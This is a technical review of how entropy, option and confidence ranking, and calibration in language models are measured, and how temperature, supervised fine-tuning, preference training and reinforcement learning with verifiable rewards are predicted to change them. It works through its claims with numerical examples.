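# Entropy, Ranking and Calibration in Language Models: What Scale and Fine-Tuning Change

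## Entropy, ranking and calibration: what each one measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, often with the space before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the token distribution. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

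People also read the probabilities as a measure of confidence. If a model is well calibrated, its probabilities match the share of answers that turn out right, so exam answers given a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Calibration is easy to confuse with entropy and ranking. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the options, and ranking concerns whether better options get higher probabilities. Further training can change one of these properties and leave another unchanged.

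### Logits, softmax and temperature

The network does not produce probabilities directly. For each token it computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write the probability of token y after the text x as

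P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x)),

where L is the logit and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary.

Take a question with four options, A to D, and suppose for now that no other token is possible. Logits of 2.08, 1.79, 1.39 and 0.69 have exponentials of 8, 6, 4 and 2. These add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if the model puts all its probability on A, and log 4, about 1.39 nats, if it spreads probability evenly over four options. The example's entropy is 1.28 nats, which is close to that of an even spread.

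Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. At T = 0.5 every logit doubles, so the exponentials 8, 6, 4 and 2 become their squares, 64, 36, 16 and 4. Dividing by the new total of 120 gives the probabilities in the third row below.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
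| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.73 |

The order is the same in every row, and this holds for temperature in general. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing all logits by one positive number strictly preserves the ranking of the tokens. A program that always picks the top option therefore gets the same questions right at every temperature, even though the entropy at T = 0.25 is little more than half its value at T = 1. Someone who saw only the top probabilities, 0.72 and 0.40, might wrongly think the bottom row came from a better-informed model.

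Training objectives can also sharpen a distribution. Unlike temperature, training can change each logit separately, so it can reorder the options while sharpening the distribution.

### Reading an answer's probability off a model

A real model also assigns probability to many thousands of tokens besides the four letters, and researchers have to decide what to count as "the probability of A". One method is to list the options under letters in the prompt, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Another is to compute the probability of each option's full text as a continuation of the question. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares these methods, which it calls label scoring and string scoring, and finds that a model's answers depend on which one the researcher picks.

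An answer letter such as D can be represented by more than one token. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, has separate entries for "D" and "D" with a space before it, and conventions differ on which one to read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tried both on 15 models. On MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, reading the version with the space raised every model's accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and moved first place from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likely continuation of a passage, the Qwen model gained more than 11%.

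One remedy is to add up the probabilities of an answer's variants. For the answer "red", *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) sums the probabilities of "red", "Red" and both forms with a leading space. Summing can change which option ranks first. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which one option has two variants at 0.25 each and another has a single variant at 0.40. The first option leads by 0.50 to 0.40 after summing, but a program that outputs the most probable token would choose the second.

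A model can also give some probability to tokens that are not among the options. Suppose the letters in the example receive 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to openings such as "The" or "Let". Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.80, is called renormalisation, and it brings back 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. It keeps the options in the same order but raises the model's confidence in A from 0.32 to 0.40. The raw figure is the chance that the next token is A, and the renormalised figure is A's share among the valid answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) note in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that researchers commonly report results from both under the same name. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* uses the sum of the raw option probabilities, which it calls the "option mass", to measure how completely a model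 keeps to the requested format.

The first token also doesn't always match the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the top letter at the first position with the written answer and finds that the letter heavily misrepresents the written answer for instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. The mismatch matters most on sensitive topics, where the model may well write a refusal. Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model respond, finding the answer letter in the response and taking the probability at that position.

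Scoring the answer's text penalizes long answers, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists the usual corrections: dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or bytes, or subtracting the log-probability of the same answer without the question. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, also discusses dividing by the number of characters.

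Besides length, the rarity of an answer's wording can affect its ranking. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model can give most of its probability to "bathtub", a sensible answer that is not on the list, and give the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". The paper's correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, so that a phrase is not ranked lower merely because it is rare. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. No single correction works best on every dataset. On HellaSwag, this one lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens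 raised it to 77.2%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that the competition cannot change the top option if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the raw figures above were for answer texts, the gap would be 0.08 and the probability on unlisted strings would be 0.20, so the top option could in principle change.

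Letter prompting avoids much of this. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that text scoring confuses how likely a string is to be the answer with how likely its wording is, and that a model can compare the options when it sees them all together. However, the model must be able to match each letter to its option.

### Two meanings of "ranks better"

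Once there is a probability for each option, a claim that one model ranks better than another can still mean two things.

Option ranking concerns whether the model places the correct option above the others. Accuracy records only whether the correct option comes first, while its rank gives its exact position. In the four-option example, the model ranks C third and D last, so it is wrong if either is correct, but the error is smaller if C is correct.

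Confidence ranking is about whether a model's right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones across many questions. Confidence here means the model's top probability on each question. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Say a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.8 and 0.5. The right answer has higher confidence in four of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A random ordering would give 0.5 on average.

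AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it at 0.67. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the confidence a model states in words with agreement among repeated samples. It uses AUROC because neither measure has a dependable numerical scale.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, review earlier work and find AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulate a model that has a 25% error rate and withholds its least confident answers. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%.

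Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of options within a question, but it can change the ranking of questions by confidence. For example, if a second question has probabilities 0.42, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.08, the model is more confident on it than on the running example at T = 1, by 0.42 to 0.40. At T = 0.5, the second question's top probability rises only to 0.50, because its second option is so close, while the running example's rises to 0.53. This reordering cannot happen when every question has only two options. With more options, changing the temperature can slightly raise or lower AUROC without changing accuracy.

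### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the four options on each of a thousand questions, and its top option is right on 400 of them. Its confidence is calibrated at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.25, its confidence in the top option rises to 0.72, but that option is still right on only 400 questions, so the model is overconfident by 0.32. If the top option had been right on about 720 questions, the sharper distribution would have been the calibrated one. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a distribution is too sharp; its probabilities have to be compared with outcomes. Researchers often use this comparison to fit a temperature.

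This is calibration of the top probability alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) defines a stronger form that covers the whole distribution, in which the second option would also have to be right 30% of the time, the third 20% and the fourth 10%. Most work on language models uses the weaker form.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

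ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N the total.

ECE depends on how the answer probability is read. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it with raw and with renormalised letter probabilities for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two values differed by 0.149 on average. The most extreme case was a Mistral model on a sentiment task with a prompt that asked for a changed output format, where ECE was 0.891 raw and 0.066 renormalised. Part of the average difference arose because one rule identified the answer and another judged it, but with a single rule for both the difference was still 0.114. *Mind the Gap* reports that moving the space before the letter into the letter's token cut the ECE of Gemma 3 4B from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points. A difference of a few percentage points in ECE between two papers may therefore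 come from the method and not from the models.

### Perfect ranking with poor calibration, and the reverse

Plaut and colleagues describe an imaginary model whose confidence is 0.9 on every correct answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, since any threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 separates right from wrong without a mistake. Its calibration is poor. If 60% of its answers are right, the ones at 0.9 are right every time and the ones at 0.8 never, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. (Putting all answers into one group would give 0.26, the gap between an average confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.60. ECE depends on the grouping.)

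Yona and colleagues describe the reverse case, a model that has a confidence of 0.6 on every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The Brier score covers both properties. For confidence in a chosen answer it is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. A single Brier score cannot show whether a model is weak in calibration or in discrimination, the power to tell right answers from wrong ones. Meteorologists have for decades split the score to find out, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) complains that machine learning seldom does. In the form that Resin uses,

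Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The calculation replaces each confidence with the actual share of right answers at that confidence. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the score, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. Discrimination is how much better the corrected score is than the score of a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy. Uncertainty is the score of that constant, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for an accuracy of 60%. The table adds a third imaginary model, which has a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and is right on 90% of them, and has a confidence of 0.3 on the other half and is right on 30% of them.

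| Confidence (all 60% accurate) | AUROC | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 or 0.3, each as often right | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 |

The model with the perfect ranking has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is the easiest to repair, because changing every 0.9 to 1 and every 0.8 to 0 lowers its score to zero. Similar relabelling can't help the model with the constant 0.6, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

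Some papers merge the uncertainty and discrimination terms. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the Brier score as calibration plus refinement, where refinement is uncertainty minus discrimination. The paper relates refinement to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), but the two are only loosely related. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.8 and every wrong answer 0.9 has an AUROC of 0, yet it has the maximum discrimination if recalibration is allowed to reverse the order of the scores.

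Resin shows that judging a method by calibration error alone can miss losses in discrimination and accuracy. The case study adjusts the probabilities of seven image classifiers with a form of histogram binning, which sorts predictions into bins and replaces each with the frequency in its bin. An earlier paper had ranked this variant best on calibration error. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, it cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its original level, but discrimination also fell, the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 89.0%. On the harder CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother correction that keeps the order of the predictions reduced miscalibration by less but lost almost no accuracy. These are image models, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier, so the same caution applies to claims that some treatment "improves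 calibration" in a language model.

### Entropy of tokens and entropy of answers

The answers discussed so far were one token or one short phrase. When a model writes out its reasoning, entropy can be measured over the tokens or over the final answers. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines both. Token-level entropy is the entropy of the token distribution, averaged over all positions in the responses. For answer-level entropy, the researchers sample 32 responses to the same question, extract the final answer from each and compute −Σ p log p, where p is the share of responses that give each distinct answer. The result is 0 if all 32 agree and 0.69 nats if they split evenly between two answers.

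Token-level and answer-level entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues compare ProRL, a small reasoning model, with the model it started from. ProRL has higher token-level entropy (0.52 against 0.44) but much lower answer-level entropy (0.66 against 1.30). Its wording is a little less predictable, while the spread of its answers has narrowed, very roughly, from that of four equally common answers to that of two. This can happen because many different derivations can end in the same number.

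A sharp token distribution can also reflect only a preference for certain wording. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) looks at how models begin their solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gives one opening token a probability of 0.995, but its solutions are right about as often when the researchers force it to start with one of the other likely tokens. The 0.995 is therefore not evidence that the model is 99.5% confident in its answer. In the base version, the distribution over opening tokens is much softer and their ranking is related to accuracy, with solutions right 70% of the time after the top token and 55% after the twentieth.

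Answers are harder to measure when they are phrases rather than numbers or letters, because different phrases can give the same answer. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice", for example, are the same answer to a question about Shakespeare. Lamb and colleagues sample several responses, use a second model to group those that mean the same, and compute confidence over the groups. They test seven ways of doing this and find no single best one.

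### The stages of training

Most evidence on entropy and calibration comes from comparing a model before and after a stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence of stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate versions.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the loss is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue rather than as a request, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

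Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss but trains the model on different text, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as pairs of a prompt and a good response.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several answers is best, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to make answers with high predicted scores more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of compared answers.

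Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed test that a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to the base model, producing a version that skipped SFT and DPO. The line between base and fine-tuned models is blurred, however, because Olmo 3's developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that came before any fine-tuning.

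## What theory predicts for each training objective

A training objective determines the distribution that a model would reach if training worked perfectly. Comparing that distribution with the model's starting distribution gives a prediction for entropy, ranking and calibration. Temperature is a useful comparison because it changes how sharp a distribution is without reordering the options. If training changes a model in a way that no temperature could, it has done more than sharpen the distribution.

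### What a temperature can and cannot change

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, of all corrections that multiply the vector of logits by a matrix and add a constant vector, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top option, whatever the logits.

They also prove that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a single distribution, unless all the options are already tied. Temperature is also the gentlest way to reach a given entropy, if KL divergence is the measure of change. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

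KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q / p).

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and large when q puts a lot of probability where p puts little. Among all distributions with the required entropy, the one with the smallest divergence from the original is the original at a different temperature, provided the original has a single most likely option.

Confidence ranking is less secure when there are three or more options. At temperature T the top probability is

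1 / (1 + Σ (p_j / p_1)^(1/T)),

where p_1 is the top option's probability at T = 1 and the sum runs over the other options. With two options there is only one ratio in the sum, so the question with the smaller ratio has the higher top probability at every temperature. With more options, a close runner-up can hold the top probability down while weaker rivals shrink away. At T = 0.5, a question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a top probability of 0.51, while one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 has 0.63, so a small lead has turned into a large deficit. A change in AUROC after training may therefore come from sharpening alone.

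Temperature also links entropy to calibration. Researchers usually fit the temperature by minimising cross-entropy on questions with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the model's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy on those answers. If its entropy is lower than its cross-entropy, the model is too sharp on average, and a higher temperature would reduce the cross-entropy.

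All of this applies to a single distribution, and averages over questions can behave differently. Suppose a model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one question, and 0.4 and 0.6 on another. Near T = 0, it answers A to the first and B to the second, an even split. At T = 1, A's average share rises to 0.65, so the overall mix of answers is less even at the higher temperature.

Raising the temperature can lower the entropy of a whole text, because language models apply the temperature separately at each token. In an example from Mattei and Loureiro, a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. At T = 1, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, and with probability 0.01 after a 0. The entropy of the two-token text is 1.077 nats at T = 0.1 but only 1.053 nats at T = 0.5. It is higher at T = 0.1 because the lower temperature makes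 the first token more likely to be 1, and the token after a 1 is harder to predict than the token after a 0.

The effect is tiny here but can be larger. Suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and a thousand equally likely continuations, while the other has only one continuation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the entropy of the text from 4.8 to 5.4 nats. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters in real language models. Applying one temperature to the probabilities of whole texts would avoid the problem, but it requires a sum over every possible text.

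### Cross-entropy and calibration

Suppose a passage continues with token y a fraction q(y) of the time, and the model gives that token probability p(y). The expected cross-entropy is −Σ q log p, which equals the entropy of q plus KL(q‖p). Only the KL term depends on the model, and it is zero when p = q. A model that fully minimised the cross-entropy would therefore be calibrated at every token, and its predictions would have the same entropy as the text.

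No real model gets that far. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make a much weaker assumption, that no simple adjustment would lower the loss. They group a model's possible responses into answer classes, with "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of the most probable class.

They then define a family of adjustments. Each one multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by some factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The factor may depend only on the model's confidence. They prove that the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers the model's expected cross-entropy. This holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of sorting responses into classes.

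The core of the proof is short. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the share of them on which the top class is right. Multiply the top class by e^τ, where τ can be positive or negative. Before rescaling, the probabilities now sum to 1 − c + c·e^τ, and the expected loss changes by

log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

At τ = 0, this change is zero and its slope is c − a. A slightly negative τ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a slightly positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident (c < a). When c = a, the slope is zero, and τ = 0 minimizes the loss because the function is convex. For a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

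The theorem covers calibration but not ranking, so the imaginary model with a constant confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60% passes the test. The prediction also applies only to the top answer. A version of the theorem covers the probabilities of all classes, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the family of adjustments then becomes too large for a model to learn, so they do not expect full calibration when there are many possible answers.

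### From the theorem to a trained model

Two more steps lead from the theorem to the claim that base models are calibrated, and neither has a full proof.

One assumption is that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, it will have learned it during pretraining. This is plausible, since lowering the loss is all that pretraining does. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a related proof as partial support. It shows that minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks removes any improvement that a small network could express.

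The other step is to show that the theorem's adjustments are easy to learn. They apply to whole responses, but a model can only change the probabilities of the next token. Suppose the first token of the answer is "Paris" with probability 0.4, "The" with 0.5 and "Rome" with 0.1, and that a response starting with "The" names Paris 60% of the time. The model's confidence in Paris is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. To lower this to 0.60, the model has to multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.64 and that of "The" by 0.79, leave "Rome" unchanged, and then rescale. The factor for "The" depends on how often that opening leads to Paris, so the model needs this information before it writes the answer.

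Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute such chances at every point in its response, a small circuit added to it can make the adjustment. The adjustment is therefore easy to express, but training may still not find it. In their final, simpler claim, they expect calibration whenever the model can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They present this claim as a heuristic and support it with experiments.

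The argument fails at this step when the model needs long reasoning. A model that solves a hard math problem over hundreds of tokens usually cannot predict its final answer at the first token. The theorem still applies, so if the model is miscalibrated, some adjustment would lower its loss, but the model has no easy way to learn that adjustment.

For training on rewards, the argument fails at an earlier step, because the equivalence between calibration and lowest loss requires a proper loss such as cross-entropy. RLHF and RLVR maximise a reward instead, and DPO's loss on pairs of answers is not a proper loss for the answers' probabilities either. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not rule out calibration after such training. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but it does not predict overconfidence either.

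Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the argument covers it, with some conditions. In the theorem, an answer is "right" if it agrees with the reference answers in the data. If the training text often repeats a misconception, a model can match the text perfectly and still be confidently wrong about the facts. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

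The loss in the theorem is the expected loss on new examples, not the loss on the training set. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new examples starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this is why some classifiers are badly overconfident. Developers of language models usually stop earlier, but SFT with many passes over a small set of examples could harm the model's calibration in the same way, even though the loss is cross-entropy.

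The argument does not depend on model size, so it predicts that a small base model will be as well calibrated as a large one when both give short answers, although the large one will be right more often.

### What a reward does to the distribution

Unlike cross-entropy, a reward for correct answers is highest in expectation when the model always gives its best guess, however uncertain that guess is. Suppose a model's top answer is right on 60% of a set of two-option questions, and the model has no way to tell which ones it gets wrong. If it gives its top answer with probability c, its expected reward is 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c), which increases linearly with c and is highest at c = 1. Expected cross-entropy on the same questions is lowest at c = 0.6.

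In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. If π is the model during training, π_ref is the starting model and r(y) is the reward for response y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the derivation of the best possible π. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

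J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it sums to some number Z instead of one. Dividing it by Z gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. The unique optimum is therefore

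π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The reward adds r(y)/β to the logit of each response. The ratio of two responses' probabilities therefore changes by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that small reward differences can change this ratio greatly. With a weak penalty such as β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 changes it by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

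Suppose a base model chooses between two answers on each of two questions. Its top answer has probability 0.60 on question 1 and 0.80 on question 2. On questions like these, that answer is right 60% and 80% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Training it with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for whichever answer it already ranks first multiplies the odds of that answer by e², about 7.4. On question 1 the odds go from 1.5 to 11.1, a probability of 0.92. On question 2 they go from 4 to 29.6, a probability of 0.97.

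The model still ranks the same answers first and is still more confident on question 2, so option ranking and confidence ranking are unchanged. Entropy has dropped from 0.67 to 0.29 nats on question 1 and from 0.50 to 0.14 nats on question 2. If accuracy stays at 60% and 80%, the model is no longer calibrated and is overconfident by 0.32 on questions like the first and by 0.17 on questions like the second.

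The table compares this with other rewards, all at β = 0.5. Each figure is the probability of the base model's top-ranked answer.

| Reward | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 for the base model's top answer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1 for the correct answer, when the model can't tell where it is wrong | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| The base model's own log-probability | 0.77 | 0.98 |
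| 1 for the other answer | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The third row is closest to RLVR on questions whose answers the model cannot learn. On questions like the first, the top answer earns 0.6 on average and the other answer 0.4, and these averages replace r(y) in the formula. The model also becomes overconfident in this case, by 0.09 on the first question and 0.13 on the second. With a weaker penalty, the probabilities of both top answers move towards 1. They keep their order at any positive β because, for a calibrated base model with two options, the log-odds rise by (2c − 1)/β, which is larger when the original confidence c is larger.

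By contrast, the model becomes underconfident on training questions whose answers it learns. If its top answer was right, that answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.92. If its top answer was wrong, that answer's probability falls to 0.17 and the correct answer replaces it with a probability of 0.83. The model is then right on all these questions, but its confidence is only 0.92 or 0.83. The formula alone therefore predicts overconfidence only where the model gets sharper without getting more accurate, which is most likely on new questions.

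### Rewards that act as a temperature, and rewards that reorder

If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, r(y) = log π_ref(y), then exp(r(y)/β) is π_ref(y) to the power 1/β, and the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β).

This is exactly the base model at a temperature of β/(1 + β), which is 0.5 when β = 1. Such training adds no information about which answers are right. It keeps the order of the options and can change the confidence ranking only in the ways that a temperature can.

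The result holds for the distribution over whole responses. Applying a temperature to that distribution would require a sum over every possible text, whereas a program applies temperature token by token. The trained model therefore need not write like the base model at a lower temperature setting.

The result also assumes that the reward comes from a fixed copy of the base model. If the reward is instead the log-probability under the model being trained, it grows as the model gets sharper. The same algebra then gives a temperature of (β − 1)/β when β is greater than 1. When β is 1 or less, the best solution puts all the probability on the response that the base model ranked first.

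Rewarding an answer other than the top one can change the ranking. The other answer overtakes the top one when its reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of the top answer's original probability divided by its own. At β = 0.5 this threshold is 0.20 on question 1 and 0.69 on question 2, so a reward of 1 for the other answer is enough to reverse both rankings. In the last row of the table, the new top answers have probabilities of 0.83 and 0.65. The order of the two questions by confidence has also reversed, since the model was less confident on question 1 before training and is now more confident on it. These changes would help if the reward came from a program that checks answers, but hurt if it came from people who prefer a fluent mistake.

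The usual model of preference training assumes that the log-odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the difference in the two answers' rewards. Under the formula, training then multiplies the ratio of the answers' probabilities by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 1.5. At β = 1, two answers that started out equally likely end up at 0.60 and 0.40, which matches the preferences. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, and the model gives A a probability of 0.98. DPO has the same optimum, because its loss comes from solving the formula for the reward.

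### Does reward training end in a single response?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about RLVR. Its Proposition 4.1 states that without an entropy term in the objective, any optimal solution gives probability 1 to a single correct response. The paper presents this as the reason RLVR makes models overconfident.

The proposition is false as stated. Suppose a question has two correct responses. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 and a model that gives one of them a probability of 1 both have an expected accuracy of 1, the maximum. The proof relies on the linear programming result that a linear objective over the set of all distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, which here is a distribution with all its probability on one response. But this shows only that some optimum is at a corner, not that every optimum is.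 Ma and colleagues concede in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses achieves the same optimal value. Dymetman treats this as the basic problem with rewards of 0 and 1, because infinitely many distributions are optimal and the reward provides no basis for choosing among them.

The error matters less for confidence in final answers. On a math problem with one right answer, all correct responses end in that answer, so every optimal distribution has an answer-level entropy of zero, whatever its token-level entropy. This certainty is well calibrated on a question the model always gets right. Ma and colleagues argue informally that it leads to overconfidence elsewhere because a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so the model will also be nearly certain on slightly different questions, where the same answer may be wrong. Their argument is plausible and does not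 depend on the proposition, but they do not estimate the size of the effect.

An argument for collapse onto one response has to come from the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one. In their simplified setting, each outcome has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps. The logit of outcome i then rises at a rate of p_i × a_i, where p_i is the outcome's probability and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. For two outcomes i and j, this gives

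d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

If both outcomes are correct, they have the same advantage, but the more probable one still gains probability relative to the other because each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is the model's accuracy on the question. A correct outcome therefore has an advantage of 1 minus the accuracy, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − accuracy) × (p_i − p_j), so the effect weakens as the model becomes more accurate.

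With rewards of 0 and 1, the collapse is slower than the exponential, unavoidable one that Sinha and colleagues describe, but it can still be large. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 on two correct responses and 0.60 on a wrong one. Solving the equation numerically gives the correct responses probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.10 when accuracy reaches 90%, and about 0.95 and 0.04 when it reaches 99%. If training had kept their original ratio of three to one, they would have had about 0.74 and 0.25 at 99% accuracy. Most of the collapse happens while the model is still making mistakes, and after that it continues ever more slowly.

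Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. The probabilities then become proportional to the rewards, so two correct responses end up equally likely. This prevents collapse, but it also erases any information in the base model's ranking of the correct responses.

They also state that their result holds with or without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. That claim is too strong, because either term changes the gradient. With a KL penalty, the optimum is π*. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio under π*, however weak the penalty. As β approaches zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with all the wrong responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the example, the two correct responses would get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

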